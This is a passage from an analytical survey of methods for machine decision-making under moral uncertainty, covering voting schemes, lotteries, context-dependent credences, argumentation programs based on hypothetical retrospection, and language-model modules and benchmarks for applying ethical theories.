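Tarsney (2019) presses this objection in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*. MacAskill's solution is to measure the size of each option, so that two halves of an option count no more than the whole. Tarsney doubts that there is any natural way to do this without making the result depend on irrelevant facts. He proposes a rule that compares options in pairs. In the medical case, Gamma beats Beta by 0.64 to 0.36 however many doses of Alpha the modeller lists. The drawback is that a theory with more than half the credence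 wins every comparison in which it has a preference, so the doctor would choose Gamma even if double effect had a credence of 0.49.

### Voting on trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman tested two voting schemes on learning agents in small grid worlds. Variance voting adds up the normalised scores. In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. Each program has the same budget of votes per episode and can use it for or against any action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Training is meant to lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which no program could do better by changing only its own votes.

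The double trolley case adds the option of pushing a large man onto the track, and the side track now has two people on it. The doomsday case adds an option that is terrible under both theories.

| | Push the man | Hit the two | Hit the X people | 
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism, double case | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology, double case | −4 | −1 | 0 |

| | Hit the one | Hit the X people | Doomsday |
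| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism, doomsday case | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology, doomsday case | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Each scheme failed in a different place:

| Case | Nash voting | Variance voting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic | The theory with the higher credence wins, whatever X is | More people on the track make throwing the switch more likely |
| Double | Almost never chooses the compromise of hitting the two | Chooses the compromise if the credences are similar |
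| Doomsday | The extra option makes no difference | The extra option makes the agent refrain more often |

Nash voting fails in the classic case because each program puts its whole voting budget on its favourite action, however slight its preference. When an episode contained two trolleys and the second value of X was unknown, the programs learned to save votes for a more important decision, and the results then depended partly on X. Nash voting also produced some compromises in the double case when the programs were trained without information about which theory they would face, which made tactical voting harder.

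Consider variance voting on a single decision in the double case, with five people on the main track and equal credences. Hitting the two people scores 0.39, while pushing the man and doing nothing each score −0.20. The compromise of hitting the two wins as long as the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75.

The same scheme does much worse in the doomsday case, because the −300 stretches the utilitarian scale so far that the difference between one death and five almost disappears. By the simplified calculation used earlier, adding the doomsday option raises the credence utilitarianism needs to win with five people on the track from about 0.57 to about 0.89, even though both theories would always reject that option. Deleting options that every theory rejects would fix this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend the fix to more complicated cases.

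They relate these failures to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Two attractive requirements for a voting system are that it never chooses an option if everyone prefers another, and that adding an irrelevant option never changes the winner. Arrow proved that, in general, a voting system that doesn't use chance can meet both only if a single voter decides everything. Variance voting meets the first requirement and fails the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does the reverse but have not proved it. Training under Nash voting was often unstable, and each variant was trained only once, so the exact boundaries in their results matter less than the general pattern.

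Credences can keep duplicate theories from gaining extra influence if the designer applies them after the votes are cast. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and deontology 0.4, and casting v votes uses v² of a theory's budget. If each theory's budget equals its credence, utilitarianism can cast √0.6 = 0.77 votes and deontology √0.4 = 0.63. But if someone splits deontology into two versions with a credence of 0.2 each, together they can cast 2 × √0.2 = 0.89 votes and win. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore give every theory the same budget and multiply its votes by its credence afterwards. Splitting a theory then doesn't change the result, as long as both versions vote the same way.

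### Lotteries and sequences of choices

An agent could also pick a theory at random, with a probability equal to its credence, and follow it. Arrow's theorem does not apply to lotteries, but this lottery ignores compromises. If one theory scores three options 0, 99 and 100 and another scores them 100, 99 and 0, the agent never chooses the option that both score 99. Repeating the lottery is also dangerous. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a theory with a credence of 0.1% that requires shutting down the internet forever. An agent that draws a new theory at every step has a 63% chance of following it at least once in 1,000 steps.

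Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. In the version they prefer, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Unlike the simple lottery, a parliament lets delegates bargain before the vote, and both sides in the previous example would have good reason to agree on the option that scores 99.

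Sequences of choices also cause problems for deterministic rules. The simplest such rule, My Favourite Theory, has the agent follow the theory in which it has the most credence. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that following this rule can lead to a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite series according to every theory the agent has any credence in. He extends the argument to the Borda rule and variance normalisation. These rules avoid comparing values across theories, but as a result, choices that seem fair individually can together be bad according to every theory.

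Learning agents have a related problem, because standard learning methods value an action by assuming that the best possible actions will follow. If several theories share control, each theory's scores are calculated as if that theory alone would determine all later actions. Suppose an agent must lie to a guard before it can push the large man. The utilitarian scores could lead it to lie so that it can push him, and the deontological scores could then stop it from pushing, so the lie would achieve nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by estimating each theory's scores from the actions that the combined agent actually takes.

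### Credences that depend on the context

All these methods use fixed credences. Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should change with the circumstances, and even from one option to another. A small robot with little time to calculate should rely less on utilitarianism, which requires predictions. Robots should also rely less on rules in situations the rules were not written for. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park shouldn't keep out an ambulance.

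In one example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin, which will be scarce if a military blockade continues. The right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. It can't predict the blockade reliably, so for the left room only, it caps the credence in utilitarianism at 0.1 and rescales the two credences to add up to 1, which gives 0.2 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for deontology.

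| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Deontology | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 0.2 | | 1.2 |

The robot saves the patient, but it would also have done so with the original credences, which give 0.6 for the left room and 1.2 for the right.

The adjustment does change the decision in a second example, making the robot choose the right room although both theories prefer the left. Act utilitarianism scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A mixed theory, which uses rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere, scores them 4 and 3. The robot multiplies its credence in any unreliable evaluation by 0.1. The only reliable one is the mixed theory's evaluation of the right room, which follows from a rule about saving lives. After rescaling, the credences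 in the two theories are still 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but become 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The left room therefore scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61.

Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with either way of adjusting the credences, but they don't consider it a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had a lower admission rate than men overall but a higher one in four of the six largest departments, largely because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into.

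The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the decision. Adding 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, making them 11 and 10, leaves the theory's preferences unchanged and would make no difference under ordinary expected choiceworthiness. But with a separate set of credences for each room, the left room now scores 8.2 and the right scores 3.9, so the robot switches to the left room. The method therefore needs a common zero point for the theories as well as a common unit.

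Also, the robot is uncertain about the blockade, not about utilitarianism. A utilitarian module could represent that uncertainty directly by giving a probability to each way the blockade might develop and calculating the expected number of lives saved in each room. The credence in utilitarianism could then stay the same for both rooms, and the robot would never act against a preference that all its theories share.

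## Resolving disagreement by argument between theories

Vetoes, rankings and votes use the verdict or score that each theory gives an option as a whole. In Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, the agent instead considers each possible outcome of an option and judges whether it could still defend the choice if that outcome occurred.

### Defending a choice after the fact

Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, starts from the everyday argument that you shouldn't drink too much tonight because you will regret it tomorrow. When the future is uncertain, the agent should look for an option that it could defend in every possible future.

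Regret is a poor guide, because people also regret decisions that were right. Someone who declines to invest in a risky company may regret it when the company booms, even though declining was sensible at the time. Hansson therefore judges each decision by the information available when the agent made it, and by the values the agent holds now. Suppose a factory owner installs a fire alarm in a temporary building and it never goes off. The owner can still defend the expense, because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, the owner may wish the building had sprinklers, but can defend not buying them if a fire was unlikely and the cost would have ruled out other investments.

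Hansson objects that people stop defending the maximisation of expected utility once something goes wrong. After an accident, companies seldom call it an acceptable part of a policy that maximised total utility. They admit that they should have done more, or they blame someone else. This may show only what companies think the public will accept, but it is a reason to want decisions that people can still justify after a bad outcome.

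When no option is defensible in every outcome, Hansson recommends the option that is most defensible in its least defensible outcome. If f(a, v) is the degree to which option a violates moral requirements, as seen from outcome v, the agent chooses the option with the smallest maximum value of f across outcomes.

In a simple example from Hansson's later work, a person chooses between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. If they toss the coin and lose, they can say that an even chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. They have no such defence for missing that chance if they take the apple. The coin toss is the right choice because it is defensible whichever way the coin lands.

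### One argument for each outcome

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this procedure into a program. For every possible outcome, the program creates an argument that it was acceptable to choose the option, given that it led to this outcome with this probability. Arguments for different options can then attack each other. Suppose option A might lead to outcome x and option B to outcome y. The argument from x attacks the argument from y if the answer to both of these "critical questions" is yes:

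1. Did y violate a moral principle that x did not?
2. Was B more likely than A to violate that principle?

Under utilitarianism, an attack succeeds only if outcome x has a higher utility than outcome y and action A had a higher expected utility than action B. The second condition means that a good decision isn't defeated just because it turned out badly. In the coin example, the apple is better than losing the toss, but the attack fails because the coin had the higher expected utility. The argument from winning the holiday succeeds against the apple.

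The program evaluates these questions for every theory and every pair of outcomes from different options. An option's acceptability is the total probability of its unattacked outcomes. The coin toss scores 1 and the apple scores 0. If no option scores 1, the program chooses the one with the highest score.

The user can give probabilities as numbers or as words such as "probable", which the program reads as 75%, give or take 12%. The user can also sort utilities into classes, so that any good in a higher class outweighs every good in a lower one. The user then doesn't have to say how many apples a holiday is worth, but Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the program would give up a free apple every day for a minute chance of the holiday.

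### The library that knows which book to recommend

The main test case is an automated university library. A student arrives the night before a test, and the library's records show that all the other students borrowed the same book. Recommending it would help the student but would use the others' data without their consent.

If the library recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6. The student's chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 for recommending the book and 0.3 for ignoring it. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out about a recommendation. Recommending therefore has eight possible outcomes and ignoring has two.

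The scores below follow from the critical questions.

| What counts morally | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing, +1 | 1 | 0.3 | recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −1 | 1 | 0.3 | recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −5 | 0.51 | 1 | ignore |
| Passing, +1; a duty not to misuse data | 0 | 0.3 | ignore |

In the first row, only the argument from the outcome in which the library ignores the book and the student fails is attacked. That outcome has a probability of 0.7, which leaves 0.3. A student who fails despite the recommendation has no complaint, because recommending gave the better chance.

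In the third row, the choice reverses by a very small margin. The expected utility of recommending is 0.54 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.29, compared with 0.30 for ignoring. With a penalty of −4.7 instead of −5, the library would recommend the book.

In the last row, two theories conflict. Recommending always misuses the data and ignoring never does, so the duty attacks all eight arguments for recommending. Utilitarianism still attacks the same argument for ignoring. Recommending scores 0 and ignoring scores 0.3, so the library ignores the book. Kolker and colleagues take the duty from data protection law, but they note that the principle of double effect would also forbid the recommendation, since the misuse of data is the means of helping the student. They suggest that HERA could supply such judgments to their program.

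The printed pseudocode does not produce exactly these scores. When two theories condemn opposite members of a pair of outcomes, it records neither attack, so ignoring the book would score 1 instead of 0.3. The library's choice is the same, but omitting these attacks could change the decision in other cases.

The method is attractive partly because every attack identifies a theory, an outcome and a better alternative. The library could tell the student that recommending the book would have given a better chance of passing but would certainly have misused other people's data. Kolker and colleagues expect such exchanges to resemble real discussions but did not test them on users.

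### From single choices to plans

The group's *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the 2023 program from single actions to sequences of actions. It handles plans like those HERA's planners judge, but with uncertain results. The user describes the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each result and a time limit. The agent chooses between policies, which can prescribe different actions in the same state at different times. A history is one course of events that could follow from a policy, and each history now supplies an argument.

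The user also gives the theories a weak ranking, in which several theories can share a rank. A higher-ranked theory can block the attacks of a lower-ranked one. For example, if utilitarianism ranks above a ban on stealing and a policy of theft is better by utilitarian standards, the ban can't attack that policy. Theories of equal rank can all attack.

The score is now a penalty, called non-acceptability, and the policy with the lowest score wins:

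N(π) = Σ P(h) × |X(π, h)|

The sum covers every history h that policy π might produce. P(h) is the probability of h, and |X(π, h)| is the number of attacks on its argument.

The algorithm has two stages:

1. It applies the Pareto test to the policies' expected results on each moral consideration and keeps only the undominated ones. The ranking plays no part at this stage.
2. It generates the histories of the remaining policies, works out the attacks and chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

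If the agent also has an ordinary goal and a budget for reaching it, the first stage discards any policy whose expected cost is over the budget, and the second stage breaks ties by cost. The budget stops an ethical investment program, for example, from giving all its money to charity before it has reached its goal. Unlike Svegliato and colleagues' constraints, which may leave no permitted policy, this method returns the least objectionable policy that fits the budget.

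The algorithm's weakness is speed, because the number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. The group recommends it only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### The lost insulin

The test case comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it.

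In the experiment, a delivery will arrive in 200 minutes, and time is divided into ten-minute steps. Without insulin, Hal dies at each step with probability 0.6 and Carla with probability 0.1. If Hal goes to Carla's house, he has a 0.2 chance of being caught and having to wait under arrest. He can leave money for Carla, and a large sum covers the cost of the insulin with probability 0.7.

Ethical egoism counts only Hal's welfare, and altruism counts only Carla's. Some runs add a ban on stealing that is either absolute or allows theft with compensation. In the last two runs, getting insulin is an ordinary goal with a budget.

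| Theories and ranking | Hal's policy | Expected utility for Hal, Carla | Non-acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | −8.93, −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | wait | −10.21, 0 | 0 |
| Hal above Carla | steal | −8.93, −1.10 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and the ban equal | steal | −8.93, −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal, Carla and the ban with compensation | steal, leave the large sum | −8.93, −1.10 | 0.147 |
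| Carla only, with the budget | steal | −18.39, −0.77 | 0 |
| Carla and the ban equal, with the budget | steal | −18.39, −0.77 | 0 |

Adding the ban more than doubles the penalty, from 0.109 to 0.237, but doesn't change what Hal does or what he and Carla can expect. The penalty measures how much there is to object to in the policy, not how good its results are.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* suggests that the 0.109 probably comes from histories in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but the other results don't fit that explanation. The same policy scores 0 when Hal's interests rank first, so the attacks on it must come from Carla's theory rather than Hal's. The probability that the theft kills Carla is also close to 0.109.

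The increase of 0.128 equals the probability that a theft happens. For that, Hal must survive the first step, avoid arrest and survive the next step, which has probability 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4. Most of the time Hal dies or is caught first, and those histories contain no theft for the ban to attack. Under the ban, a policy of stealing therefore becomes more acceptable the more likely it is to fail.

The compensation result fits the same pattern. The large sum has a 0.3 probability of not covering the cost, so the score is 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.147. However, the published table ranks Carla's interests below Hal's in this run, which should have blocked the attacks from Carla's theory and left a score of about 0.038. The ranking in the table is therefore probably a misprint.

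A score of 0 in the budget runs can mean that the budget removed all the innocent policies, because an argument can be attacked only from an available alternative. In the last run, Hal steals although the ban is in force. The penalty is still 0 because every policy that fits the budget involves a risk of theft, so none is better than another under an absolute ban.

### A duty that is certain to be broken

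In the library, recommending the book scored 0 because it was certain to break a duty that ignoring the book would keep. No benefit of recommending it could have raised that score. Suppose a patient will survive with probability 0.99 if a doctor breaks a confidence, and with probability 0.01 if the doctor keeps it. Breaking the confidence scores 0, while keeping it scores 0.01 for the history in which the patient survives anyway, so the 2023 program selects keeping it. An option that is certain to break a duty that an alternative would keep can at best tie, and only if every argument for every alternative is also attacked.

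The 2025 version has a similar problem in a smaller form of the insulin case, which the paper uses to explain the method. Hal has two hours to wait and dies in each hour with probability 0.6, so his chance of dying is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If he steals, the theft is certain to succeed, with these results:

- Both live, with probability 0.6.
- Only Hal dies, with probability 0.15.
- Only Carla dies, with probability 0.15.
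- Both die, with probability 0.1.

A death counts −10, so the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. When utilitarianism and the ban rank equally, utilitarianism attacks the histories in which Hal waits and dies, and the ban attacks every history in which he steals. Waiting gets a penalty of 0.84 and stealing gets 1.0, so Hal waits. He would still wait if stealing were certain to save him and harmless to Carla, because the ban would give stealing the same penalty of 1.0.

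The theories have equal rank here, but the ban works almost like a veto. The full experiment avoids this only because Hal is very unlikely to complete the theft. A modeller who wants a duty to yield in an emergency has to rank it lower, but then any gain in utility, however small, overrides it.

The problem comes more from the machine version than from Hansson's rule. Suppose misusing the data is a minor wrong, with a degree of 1, and needlessly leaving a student to fail has a degree of 2. Hansson's rule then selects recommending the book, because the worst outcome of recommending it is less indefensible than the worst outcome of ignoring. The program can't reach that result because its attacks have no strength and it adds up only the probability of being attacked. But applying Hansson's rule requires someone to put a broken duty and a failed test on the same scale, which brings back the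 difficulty of comparing theories.

### Counting theories and dividing outcomes

The 2023 program considers only whether an argument is attacked, not how many attackers it has, so adding a copy of a theory changes nothing. The 2025 penalty counts attacks. In the small insulin case, suppose the modeller adds Hal's egoism as a third theory of equal rank. It attacks the same histories as utilitarianism, in which Hal waits and dies, so the penalty for waiting rises from 0.84 to 1.68. The penalty for stealing stays at 1.0, so Hal now steals, even though utilitarianism had already counted his life. The modeller can't prevent this by dividing credence between overlapping theories, because a weak ranking has no credences.

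This calculation counts each theory at most once per history, as the paper's diagram of the case does, and this is clearly the better reading. The printed formula, taken literally, counts every attacking argument. Waiting has three histories, in which Hal survives, dies in the first hour or dies in the second. Each of them attacks every argument for stealing, so the penalty for stealing would be 3.0 instead of 1.0. If the modeller also divided "both live" into four slightly different outcomes, all better than Hal's death, the penalty for waiting would be 4 × 0.84 = 3.36, and Hal would steal. The group's program pools histories that have exactly the same moral value, so exact copies don't add to the penalty, but outcomes that differ slightly still do.

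Even then, how the modeller divides outcomes can matter, because any difference in utility is enough for an attack. In the library example, suppose the modeller splits passing into an ordinary pass, worth 1, and a distinction, worth 1.1, and one pass in ten is a distinction whichever option the library chooses. The argument from a recommendation that led to a distinction now attacks the argument from an ordinary pass without the book, and the program treats missing a distinction as just as serious an objection as failing the test. The acceptability of ignoring the book therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.03, although the student's prospects are practically the same.

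### The worst of both worlds

Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that combining incompatible theories could lead to "worst of both worlds" solutions. They give no example, but it is easy to construct one. A robot is looking after a sick patient, and its theories are utilitarianism and a ban on burglary. It has three options:

- It can break into a pharmacy for a medicine that is certain to cure the patient, with a utility of 10.
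- It can do nothing, which leaves the patient ill, with a utility of 0.
- It can give the patient an untested drug that cures with probability 0.6, for a utility of 10, and kills with probability 0.4, for a utility of −1,000.

The ban attacks the burglary, which scores 0. Utilitarianism attacks doing nothing, which also scores 0, because the burglary has better results. Nothing attacks the argument from a cure by the untested drug, since no outcome is better and no burglary took place. The drug scores 0.6, so the 2023 method chooses it. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −394, far worse than doing nothing, and the ban on burglary does not rank one above the other. The method chooses a gamble that neither theory recommends because each theory has removed the option that the other could have accepted.

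The first stage of the 2025 algorithm was meant mainly to narrow the search, but it also prevents this failure. Doing nothing has a higher expected utility than the untested drug and complies with the ban equally well, so it dominates the drug, and the algorithm discards the drug before any argument begins. This safeguard doesn't work if a third theory rates the drug even slightly better than every alternative, because no alternative then dominates it.

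Even without such a filter, Hansson's procedure would be less likely to accept the drug, because it focuses on the outcome in which a choice is hardest to defend, which here is the patient's death. It also assesses the whole course of events, whereas the group's program assesses each history only from its end. Kolker and colleagues ask whether an agent may ignore unhappiness that it caused along the way and later made up for.

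*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) builds each argument from one individual's moral reason for or against an action, instead of from a theory's view of an outcome. Arguments that reach opposite conclusions about the action attack each other. The paper recommends entering non-moral facts separately as axioms, so that only moral reasons are in dispute. The insulin experiment already comes close to arguing from individuals' reasons, since egoism and altruism there each represent one person's welfare.

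## Using language models and trained classifiers as modules

HERA, the Berreby framework and the planners built on hypothetical retrospection all need someone to write a formal description of each case. A language model can instead read the case in ordinary words and return a verdict under a named theory, so nobody has to list variables, equations or utilities. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) proposed combining several models, each following a different ethical theory.

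### From text to verdicts

For the care robot's lie to Mr Smith, such a program would work like this:

1. Someone describes Mr Smith, the robot and the lie in a paragraph.
2. The program sends the paragraph to a language model several times. One prompt asks for a judgment by utilitarian standards, another by Kantian standards, and so on.
3. The model returns a verdict or a score for each theory, usually with a short reason.
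4. A resolution rule, such as a vote or a weighted average, combines the answers.
5. The program outputs a decision, or a reward for training another system.

The prompts are the modules, so a new theory takes a paragraph of instructions instead of a logical formula.

Some published prompts combine these steps. One prompt in *Where Paths Split* (2026) instructs a model to judge whether a narrator behaved acceptably and to name the theory, deontology or utilitarianism, that its answer relies on. The model gives the verdict and the theory in the same reply, so it can choose a theory to fit the verdict. A baseline prompt in the paper gives the two theories percentage weights. Any weighing then happens inside the model, so there are no separate verdicts to inspect.

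A prompt in *MET* (2026) lets the model choose how to handle moral uncertainty. The options include committing to one theory, comparing several, choosing the most probable answer and maximising expected value. A developer using this prompt would not know in advance which method the program would apply to a case.

Developers can also train a model to follow a theory. *MoralReason* (2025) used 680 ambiguous scenarios with examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning. The training rewarded both the decision and the reasoning, so that the model would learn to apply a theory to new cases.

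### Turning moral judgments into a reward

*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes AMULED, a system that uses prompts based on ethical theories to train agents in simple simulations. AMULED has five modules, one each for consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. In the main experiments, all five are the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions.

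The agent first learns its ordinary task by reinforcement learning, without any ethics. The program then describes each situation in text, and each module gives every available action a belief value, which states how good the action is according to its theory. A formula combines the five sets of values, and the agent trains again with this reward:

reward = combined moral value of the action − λ × change from the original behaviour

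The second term stops the agent from forgetting its task, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

The combining formula comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the rest. The conflict between two modules with belief values m₁ and m₂ is

H((m₁ + m₂)/2) − H(m₁)/2 − H(m₂)/2

where H is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. Suppose there are two actions and a module gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Its conflict with a module that gives 0.8 and 0.2 is only 0.014, but its conflict with one that gives 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.531.

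The formula gives less weight to a moral theory that disagrees with the other four, even though that theory may be working exactly as its defenders intend. For example, if an action violates a right that only one of the five theories includes, that theory's verdict against the action counts for less. This weighting makes more sense for thermometers, because one that disagrees with four others is probably broken.

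Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two tasks. In the first, a robot crosses an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk. The grid contains five crying babies and six sleeping ones, and entering a baby's square soothes it if it is crying or wakes it if it is asleep. AMULED did better on the ethical goals than an agent trained on feedback that was called "human" but came from programmed rules. An agent given a handwritten reward of +1 for each crying baby soothed and −1 for each sleeping baby woken did better still.

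The second task is a driving simulation in which a car must avoid collisions and can rescue trapped grandmothers by driving through their positions. A handwritten reward gave 400 points for a rescue and 20 for staying in lane. The agent trained on it rescued many grandmothers but crashed and changed lanes too often. AMULED rescued fewer and drove better, though it still had more collisions than an agent trained only to drive. The comparison would be more convincing if Dubey and colleagues had also tried smaller rescue rewards, since 400 points is likely to encourage reckless driving.

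The consequentialist module produced the fewest rescues, because it favoured staying in lane. Perhaps it gave more weight to the risk of a collision, but nobody checked whether its judgments followed from consequentialism. Dubey and colleagues leave a review by ethicists and a study with human participants to future work.

In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) objects that the moral scores affect only how the agent pursues its goal, not whether it should pursue it. The reward formula supports this objection, since it penalises any departure from the original behaviour, whatever that behaviour was for. For example, a robot trained to deliver stolen goods would still deliver them, but would learn to avoid waking babies on the way.

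### Recognising a theory and applying it

*Beyond Binary Moral Judgment* (Aijaz, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained classifier that reads a moral case and estimates which theories the case reflects. It outputs a distribution over consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, and also picks one of 15 sub-theories, such as act utilitarianism, Stoic virtue ethics or divine command theory.

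The dataset has 450 cases, 30 for each sub-theory. They come from *Moral Compass*, a dataset by Aijaz, Batra and colleagues, which draws on people's own accounts in online forums. Where there were too few cases for a sub-theory, the language model DeepSeek wrote more. The classifier receives three kinds of input:

- **Theory scores.** DeepSeek V3 divides a total of 1 among the three broad theories for each case. Further numbers record how close the leading theories are.
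- **Text embeddings.** Three language-processing models turn the text into a list of 1,920 numbers that represents its meaning.
- **Contextual features.** These include how severe the consequences are, how long they last, what the agent intended and which principles the action upheld or violated.

Three standard machine-learning methods each make a prediction from these inputs, and a fourth combines the predictions. Aijaz and colleagues then removed some of the inputs to see how much each contributed.

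| Inputs | Accuracy on the 15 sub-theories |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 88.89% |
| Without the theory scores | 85.56% |
| Without the contextual features | 81.11% |
| Text embeddings only | 77.78% |

Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the text alone is very informative. The differences between the rows are less certain. The percentages match 80, 77, 73 and 70 correct answers out of 90, which would be a fifth of the dataset. If that was the test set, the theory scores made a difference of only three cases. DeepSeek also wrote some of the cases from a description of the sub-theory they were meant to illustrate, so the classifier may have learned to recognise DeepSeek's wording.

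The classifier mostly confused sub-theories of the same broad school. It was more than 70% confident in only about 15% of cases, and Aijaz and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to people. But they also rescaled the probabilities to make them look more decisive, which cut the average entropy from 1.66 to 0.61. The rescaling adds no information about the cases and hides some of the mixture of theories that the system was built to show.

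A classifier of this kind can't fill in a row of a verdict table. Suppose a woman lies to comfort a friend and explains that the lie will spare him pain. The classifier might label the case act utilitarian because she reasons about consequences. But an act utilitarian module has to work out whether the lie has better consequences than the truth, and it might forbid the lie. A Kantian module also has to give a verdict, even though nothing in her explanation sounds Kantian.

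Using the distribution as credences would be a mistake for the same reason. The scores add up to 1, but a score of 0.7 for consequentialism means that the case resembles consequentialist reasoning, which is no evidence that consequentialism is true. A program that used these scores as weights would favour whichever theory the storyteller happened to invoke. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their system selects the best-fitting theory and does not resolve conflicts.

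### A proposal to search for compromises

Yaacov wants a language model to do more than collect one verdict per theory. His system would first build a "moral map" of the people affected and the considerations at stake. It would then look for a solution that satisfies every consideration or, failing that, for a compromise or a way to compensate whoever loses out. If none of these worked, it would expand the map, weigh the reasons on each side and choose. A duty to apologise or make amends might remain afterwards.

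In one of Yaacov's examples, a patient wants a breeze, but an open window would bother another patient who is sensitive to cold. A robot nurse solves the problem by placing a quiet fan near the first patient. HERA could not find this solution unless the modeller had listed the fan as an option. This inability to invent options is a more serious limitation than the one Yaacov attributes to logic-based systems, which is that they let a single theory govern each decision. His criticism is not quite right, because the Berreby framework, which he includes, applies all eight of its rules to a case and has no procedure for choosing one.

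The system would also have a moral threshold that rules out some conclusions even if a recognised theory supports them. Yaacov would rule out refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, even if deontology supports the refusal, and killing one person for organs that would save five, even if act utilitarianism supports the killing. His system would therefore use edited versions of the theories.

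Yaacov did not build or test the system. He calls it a conceptual blueprint and leaves basic questions open, such as when the map is complete and which prompts would produce this kind of reasoning. There is no evidence yet that a model following these steps would find better compromises than one asked directly for a solution.

### Can a model stay within one theory?

A language model is a usable module only if it follows the theory in its prompt. *MoReBench* (2025) includes 150 scenarios that test this, divided equally among five theories. Two of the theories have not come up in the main systems. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism forbids actions that break principles nobody could reasonably reject, while David Gauthier's contractarianism derives morality from a bargain between self-interested people.

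Experts in moral philosophy wrote a list of criteria for each scenario, covering what a good answer should include or avoid under the assigned theory. A second language model then checked each answer against the list. In a separate check, its markings agreed with those of human experts about as well as a second expert's did. These are the scores out of 100 for final answers:

| Theory | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | Average of 14 models |
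| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kantian deontology | 81.3 | 76.9 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | 80.7 | 75.5 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 76.2 | 74.6 | 63.6 | 73.5 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 78.9 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 73.1 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 78.3 | 67.3 | 55.6 | 68.8 |

These are the top models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the test. All date from 2025 and have several successors, so current models may well do better. Even so, the order of the theories suggests that a multi-theory reasoner built from one language model would represent some theories better than others.

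The comparison between models is less reliable, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Claude's answers averaged about 2,800 characters and Gemini's about 6,600. When *MoReBench* scored the reasoning that models produced before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score fell from 73.4 to 35.0. However, companies often publish only a summary of this reasoning, which leaves things out.

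Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* underestimates models. They gave models the experts' task of writing lists of criteria, instead of asking them to answer the dilemmas. On 100 cases from the main part of the benchmark, which doesn't assign a theory, the lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' criteria. The same models' ordinary answers scored 68.2 to 71.9. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule on generality, and that rewriting them raised the scores by 18.4 points on average.

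High coverage of the criteria is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they can use them. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, covered 86.2% of the criteria and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. If such different models score alike, the test probably measures something easier than moral reasoning. A module also has to leave out considerations that are irrelevant under its theory, and doing so does not raise its coverage score.

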